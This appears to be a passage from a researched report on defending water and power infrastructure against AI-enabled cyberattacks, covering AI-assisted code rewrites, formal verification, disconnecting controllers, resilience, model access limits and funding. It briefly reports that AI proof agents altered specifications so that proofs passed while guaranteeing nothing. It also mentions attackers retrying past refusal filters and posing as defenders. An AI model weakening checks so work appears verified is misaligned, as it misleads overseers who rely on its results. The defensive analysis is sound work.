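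Bradley and Sastry want to use AI to rewrite widely used open-source software that has too few maintainers. daily.dev, summarizing an article in IEEE Spectrum, gives the goal as 100 million lines by 2030 for $100 million, or $1 per line. Of the six translated programs, one with 6,332 lines cost 11 cents per line, and another with 7,525 lines cost 6 cents per line. At those rates, the AI would cost $6 million to $11 million, leaving about 90% of the budget for people to check and maintain the results.

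The budget therefore looks plausible, but large programs may cost more per line than small ones. According to daily.dev, AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines under expert supervision, but there are few Rust experts to provide it. The open-source projects may also refuse to adopt the translated code if people can't maintain it.

Companies have started larger rewrites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how AI helped convert Bun, a programming tool with 22 million downloads a month, to Rust from another language that isn't memory-safe. At Microsoft, Galen Hunt wrote in December 2025 that he aimed to eliminate all the company's C and C++ by 2030, with a target of one engineer converting a million lines a month. Van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes Hunt's post and warns that the old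 systems behind taxes, payments and social security need continuous attention.

AI has made proofs even easier to produce. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reported that a model small enough for companies to run on their own computers had proved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, or 52%. By July, general programming agents such as Claude Code did better than systems built to write proofs, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

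Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, then used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel for teaching. Their project can be compared with seL4:

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | About 8,700 lines of C, plus assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Labor | 20 to 22 person-years | Two researchers for 102 days |
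| Length of the proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Several processor cores at once | Not in the versions verified | Yes |
| Proof that programs can't read one another's secrets | Yes, apart from timing | No |

Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent less than 0.6 person-years on the project, under one-thirtieth of the labor seL4 took. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. The agents also found 11 bugs in xv6. When the researchers changed the kernel, an agent typically repaired the proof in 35 minutes, so a company could verify each new version of its software before releasing it.

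But these were experts at MIT who planned the proof in detail and gave the agents 6,058 instructions, totaling about 160,000 words. They also proved only that xv6 does nothing forbidden, not that it always keeps working. A system that freezes forever could satisfy the theorem, and that gap would be serious for a pump controller.

Anthropic has tried a weaker kind of proof on much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that no input below a certain size could cause a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего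 ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) are limited to 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. A library could pass and still give wrong answers. Most office computers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover a whole x86 Linux program. Zellic, a security company, also used AI to produce it.

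Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. Galois worked on HACMS and sells verification, so it benefits from this view. The results from 2026 support the argument for small kernels and widely used libraries, but they don't yet show that anyone could verify all the software on an ordinary computer.

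### What a skilled attacker could still use

A wrong specification is harder to detect now that AI can write proofs longer than anyone will read. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents sometimes changed a specification to make the proof easier, and that some of the changed specifications guaranteed nothing. They once thought they had nearly proved that xv6 protects its files in a crash, until an agent told them that the theorem assumed a fresh copy of the disk after every restart, so there was nothing to protect. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not fully read.

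Better engineering can make such mistakes rarer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept the specifications in separate files from the proofs, so the agents could tell which files to leave alone. To trust their final theorem, a person has to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and the model of the processor, but not the 1.6 million lines of proof. A mistake in the definitions or the model could still escape notice.

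The proof must also be about the real program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which an AI model translated software into a mathematical form and found bugs that led to 16 fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about the translation would establish that the original software was correct only if the two matched. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that could sell help with this problem, but the xv6 episode supports their warning.

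Hardware can also invalidate a proof. For example, a cosmic ray can change a value in memory. Engineers can correct most random faults like this by storing extra information or comparing the results of several processors.

A deliberate backdoor is harder to find, because its maker will try to hide it from tests. One company may design a chip, another may supply part of the design, and a third may manufacture it. An insider at any of these companies could alter the chip, and someone could replace it during shipping. A proof about the design doesn't establish that the factory followed it.

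*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing AI agents designed a verified network chip and submitted it for manufacture after weeks of evening and weekend work. Verification makes flaws in the design less likely, but the buyer still has to trust the factory.

Buyers can protect the most important equipment by using three processors from different companies and having the equipment act only on answers that at least two of them give. If each processor has an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. The risk is higher if the same factory made all three, and the part that compares their answers must also be trustworthy.

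The time a program takes to run can reveal secrets even when its output is correct. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lowercase letters from left to right and stops at the first wrong letter. A guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to fail. If an attacker can measure the difference, they can find the password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Trying every combination could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion, guesses.

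Programmers can prevent this leak by always checking all eight letters. Other leaks come from processor parts that programs share, such as the cache (a small, fast memory). One program can sometimes learn what another has been doing by measuring how quickly its own data arrives. Sison (2026) explains that some x86 and Arm processors gave the operating system no way to clear or disable all these parts, so software could not close every leak. Researchers are now extending seL4's proofs to cover timing, but some computers will also need new chips.

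Engineers can prevent many credential thefts by replacing passwords with physical security keys. A key answers a different challenge at each login and never reveals its secret, so a fake login page can't collect anything to reuse. An attacker could still steal the key, or hijack a computer after its owner has logged in.

A plant has to let someone change how it operates, so no engineering can guarantee that an attacker won't deceive the staff. But engineering can limit the damage. For example, the control software could let one operator adjust a chemical dose within a safe range but require a second person to approve any dose outside it.

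Computers therefore can't be secure against every attacker, but removing software flaws would still make mass attacks much harder. An AI agent can use the same flaw against thousands of plants over the internet. To exploit a backdoor in the plants' chips, an attacker would usually have needed someone in the supply chain years earlier. Deceiving staff is the more serious remaining danger, because AI can also deceive many people at once.

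### Why have so few plants adopted these methods?

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why formal verification is rare. Many systems have no tools for it, using the tools that do exist is expensive, and people may not adopt the verified software. AI helps most with the first two problems.

Speed is a smaller obstacle than compatibility. Klein and colleagues report that seL4 was the fastest kernel of its kind, and DARPA's test pilots noticed no difference in the protected helicopter. But a replacement has to work with all the equipment and software a company already uses.

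On modern computers, a virtual machine can solve part of this problem. In 2025, Collins Aerospace ran its existing, unmodified software for a group of surveillance drones on seL4. The test simulated the mission but used real hardware. A manufacturer could start the same way and later rewrite the most important parts, as Boeing did.

Many plants can't take such an easy first step. An old PLC may lack the memory or processor features to run a virtual machine, and usually only its manufacturer can replace its software. Even if the manufacturer does so, the plant faces the same testing and downtime as with any patch.

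Cheaper proofs don't remove these costs. Suppose a manufacturer spends $1 million to verify the software in 100,000 controllers, and each plant spends $5,000 per controller to buy and install the new model. The proof costs $10 per controller, or 0.2% of the total, so a water utility would pay almost the same price even if AI made the proof free.

A verified controller might not solve the plant's most urgent problem, because if it correctly follows an old protocol that doesn't authenticate commands, it will still carry out an intruder's commands. The plant also needs a protocol that does authenticate them, and the control room and every other device that sends commands must support it. Utilities therefore have a reason to wait until they can replace the equipment together, and few can afford to do that before it wears out.

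## What can protect infrastructure before its software is replaced?

Many controllers will stay in service for another decade, so their owners have to protect them as they are. They can take the controllers off the public internet and prepare to keep water and power flowing when computers fail. AI developers can make their best models harder for attackers to use, or slow down to give defenders more time.

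| Measure | Speed | Cost | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing exposure | Days to months | Low, mostly staff time | The July 2026 attacks on exposed PLCs | Utilities may not know about every connection |
| Limiting damage | Weeks for backups and drills, years for large spare machines | Low for drills, high for machines | Manual operation in Ukraine and Pennsylvania | Too few trained staff if many sites fail at once |
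| Limiting access to AI | Immediate for a new model | Falls on developers and their customers | Refusals in tests, closed accounts | Open-weight models catch up within months |
| Slowing AI development | Weeks to years | Lost revenue and slower research | Forecasts only | Rivals can carry on |

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of these companies sell security products, but AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months suggests a similar deadline.

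### Taking controllers off the internet

The attackers who disrupted American water systems in July 2026 targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that anyone on the internet could contact. A utility can keep its existing controllers and block this access by disconnecting them from the internet and making remote staff log in through a gateway, a separate computer that checks who they are. It can also replace default passwords and put a firewall between its office and control networks.

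FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) recommends another inexpensive protection, which is to keep the physical key switch found on some PLCs in the "run" position. This blocks changes to the control program, but an engineer may have to drive to the site and turn the key before each update.

CISA's July count allows a rough estimate of how many of that month's attacks these steps would have stopped. According to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, all the systems counted were exposed to the internet, commonly through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. Disconnecting them all would therefore have blocked this route in every case.

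Utilities would overlook some connections. CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed modems that may not appear in any records, and that routine scans may miss them. Even utilities with mature security programs should check for these modems.

Attackers can also break through the gateway. Dragos (2026) reports that 73% of the incidents it responded to involved gateways or virtual private networks (encrypted connections for remote staff) that attackers had exploited or entered with reused credentials. Dragos sees only the intrusions that clients ask it to investigate, so this figure doesn't measure how often gateways fail. Still, these incidents show that a gateway needs prompt patches and strong logins of its own.

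If utilities had found and removed 90% of the exposed connections, and 90% of the new gateways had kept the attackers out, about 81 of every 100 July attempts would have failed. If both figures were 70%, about 49 would have. These percentages are guesses, but they suggest that basic precautions would have stopped between half and four-fifths of the attempts.

The same precautions would have done less against the year's AI-driven break-ins. The attackers who got into at least seven energy companies entered through government websites, and the attacker in Monterrey started in the utility's office network. Disconnecting PLCs from the internet doesn't stop an intruder who is already in the office network. A utility also needs a well-guarded boundary between IT and OT, like the password-protected one that stopped Claude in Monterrey.

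The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar networks set up by outside contractors. An attacker who learns one of these layouts can repeat the attack on the contractor's other customers. But the contractor can also fix a flaw in the layout for all of them, so officials may protect small utilities faster by contacting a few dozen contractors than by writing to thousands of towns.

### Preparing to run without computers

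Resilience is the ability to keep a service running, or restore it quickly, after an attack succeeds. Geller (2026) reports in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* that the US government has shifted its strategy in recent years from prevention toward resilience.

In the July attacks, some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. They recommend routine tests of manual controls, standby systems and recovery plans.

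Manual operation takes many people. If a utility has 12 pumping stations and each needs someone on site around the clock, it has to fill 36 eight-hour shifts a day. A rural operator who normally runs several systems alone could not run them by hand for long. Utilities can agree in advance to lend one another staff, but that works poorly if an attack hits the whole region.

A one-way data link, like the data diodes in RAND's data center design, can carry readings from a water plant's control network to its office. Business staff can still see how much water the plant is pumping, but an intruder in the office can't use the link to send a command. In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommended such links where they suit the plant. They don't suit a utility whose staff have to control distant pumps from home, because the link would block their commands too.

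Backups help only if the attacker can't reach them and hasn't already altered them. At least one organization attacked in July found changes to the control programs at several of its sites. Restoring a backup made after the intrusion, without checking it, would have reinstalled the attacker's changes. A plant needs an offline copy from before the attack and someone who knows how to load it.

A spare PLC with a clean copy of the program can replace one whose password an attacker has changed. It costs far less than a spare for a large generator, which can take months to build. Utilities can share the most expensive spares, as long as they don't all need them at once.

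The argument for putting resilience ahead of secure software is that resilience works even against flaws nobody has found yet. A crew trained to run pumps by hand can do so whether the attacker used a zero-day, a stolen password or an AI model that didn't exist when the crew trained. The same training helps after a storm or a faulty software update. Utilities can also start with the equipment they already own, while secure controllers could take decades to reach every plant.

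Faster recovery can also reduce harm as much as better prevention. If attackers disabled 10 water plants a day, cutting recovery from three days to one would reduce the number out of service at any time from 30 to 10. Preventing two-thirds of the attacks would have the same effect.

This argument is strong for small water utilities, whose pumps are simple enough to run by hand. It is weaker for a regional grid, where operators have to balance supply and demand continuously and attackers might destroy machines that take months to replace. It also doesn't apply to secrets such as AI model weights, which a company can't take back once they are stolen. Resilience therefore addresses much of the worry about mass outages but little of the argument that cybersecurity must come first.

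### Keeping the best models from attackers

AI developers can release a new model in stages, starting with people who will use it for defense, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Each stage gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model.

Identity checks let an AI developer keep giving defenders more access than it gives the public. Sina Finance's *Anthropic推出范围更广的网络安全防御计划* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic offered cyber defenders versions of Claude without the usual restrictions on hacking. Defenders need such versions because testing a network involves many of the same steps as attacking it. The checks must be reliable, because the Chinese group that misused Claude in 2025 also claimed to be testing defenses.

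Misuse filters apply to everyone else. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate is 91.5%, so if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get each forbidden answer. Each refusal would also give OpenAI a reason to examine the account.

A developer can also leave descriptions of attacks out of the training data so that the model learns less about hacking. Unlike a filter, this protection stays with the model after other people download it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot lowered its model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing such material.

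Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%. The removal took away 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. The remaining gain probably came from general progress in programming, as AISI would expect, and Moonshot couldn't give up that progress without ruining the product. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

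All these limits are temporary, because attackers will eventually be able to run an equally capable open-weight model themselves. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a limit on a new closed model protects against its abilities for roughly that long.

The value of those months depends on how quickly an organization installs patches. Suppose the patches are available when the period begins:

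| Half of the remaining machines patched every | Unpatched after 4 months | Unpatched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 0.8% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% |

A company that patches half of its unpatched machines each month would be nearly finished by the time attackers caught up, while a plant that takes 180 days to patch half would still have about half of its machines exposed. Access limits therefore help office networks much more than industrial ones, unless plants use the time for something faster than patching, such as disconnecting their controllers.

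### Slowing AI development

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the company's security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

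In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is probably small because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and the delay didn't bind its competitors.

A three-day delay helps a browser maker that already has a patch ready. It would do almost nothing for a plant that needs 180 days to patch half of its machines, because the plant would patch only about 1% of its remaining unpatched machines in that time, compared with about 75% in a year. To help industrial plants, a slowdown would therefore have to last many months and cover most leading developers, including those that publish their models' weights.

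The forecast may understate the benefit because it measures only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, it also makes it harder for a thief to bypass its filters and account checks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This pause may protect utilities more than the training delay does, because an attacker can't use a model that only Anthropic's staff can run, unless someone steals it.

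Slowing down also hinders defenders, who use the same models to find flaws and write patches. But during a pause of a few months, maintainers could still work through the thousands of flaws already reported, and plants could catch up on installing existing patches.

### Who can require protection?

Most of these precautions have long been recommended, but many utilities haven't taken them. In 2023, EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two water industry associations, arguing that EPA had created a new duty without the usual rulemaking process. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and EPA withdrew it in October. The court never made a final ruling on whether EPA had the authority, but the defeat discouraged the agency from relying on existing law again.

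EPA can still require water systems to assess their risks and keep emergency plans, and it can act on critical flaws in an emergency, as Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky explain in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). The risk assessment requirement covers only community systems that serve more than 3,300 people. This exempts about 80% of community systems, but the rest supply more than 90% of the people community systems serve. The larger gap is that a utility can complete an assessment without fixing the problems it finds.

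Congress could give EPA clearer authority. A House bill from 2024 would have let an industry-led body write security rules for EPA to approve, much as the electricity industry does for large power plants and transmission lines. After the July attacks, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would set stricter standards for some water systems than for others and provide $600 million a year for security. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that federal efforts have stagnated and that states are writing their own rules.

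The government can also make cybersecurity a condition of its funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity* points out that federal funding bills rarely address cybersecurity, even when the recipients will spend the money on computers. A grant for new pumps, for instance, could require that their controllers stay off the public internet. This avoids the dispute over the EPA's authority, because a utility that dislikes the condition can refuse the grant.

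The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires operators in energy, transport, water, health and other sectors to manage their security risks, keep backups and plan for recovery. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. For the most important operators, member countries must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

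NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, including many small utilities. Most EU countries also missed the October 2024 deadline to write it into national law. Still, the power to fine large operators gives regulators more influence over them than advice alone would.

### Who pays for it?

A rule without money would be hardest on the smallest utilities. If basic protection costs $20,000, a utility with 50,000 households would have to charge each one 40 cents, while a utility with 500 would have to charge each one $40. American programs in 2026 therefore mostly offered free help:

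| Program | Money | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250, from the White House | Free services from 13 companies, no budget announced | Volunteers in Texas, which has over 7,400 public water systems |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Not announced | Customers of 11 partner companies |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, from Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute | About $10 million | Up to 500 water, power and gas utilities |

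Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) describes Project Watershed 250 as a six-month pilot that could later expand to other states. According to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), participating utilities will get security assessments and practical help with repairs. The agency didn't announce how many had joined, so it is too early to say whether the pilot will reach the utilities that most need it, which often have nobody available to apply.

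Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the government had also spent a year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would normally lead such work. But a June executive order asked federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global.

Anthropic's program, announced on October 8, will provide models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that utilities already hire, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. This is a sensible way to reach plants because those companies know the equipment. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how the partners will test fixes without disrupting service.

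Anthropic (2026) admits that Project Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though its partners found many flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, also quotes the company as conceding that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". The admission is credible because it runs against Anthropic's interest in selling AI. Even with better models, utilities would still need money for spare controllers and staff for pumping stations at night.

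An earlier Anthropic program offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in Claude credits, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, enough for 150 governments at the maximum. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI program for water systems, electricity providers and regional banks.

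The foundation set up by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organization, is more specific about its reach. It has $10 million and places for 500 utilities, which comes to $20,000 each if every place fills. Even if all 500 were community water systems, they would be only 1% of the country's total. Accenture says the foundation will support services that more than 100 million Americans rely on. That figure probably covers all the utilities that could apply, because 500 utilities would have to serve an average of 200,000 people each to reach it. Utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, and by the founders' count 97% of utilities qualify.

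The companies also gain from giving their products away, because a utility that learns to use a free tool may later buy more from the same maker. This is acceptable if the tool works, but it may lead utilities to choose monitoring software over cheaper steps such as removing a forgotten modem.

The Senate bill's $600 million a year is 60 times the foundation's initial $10 million. Divided equally among about 49,500 community water systems, it would come to about $12,000 each per year. No system could hire a security specialist with that, but ten neighboring utilities could pool their shares and hire one.
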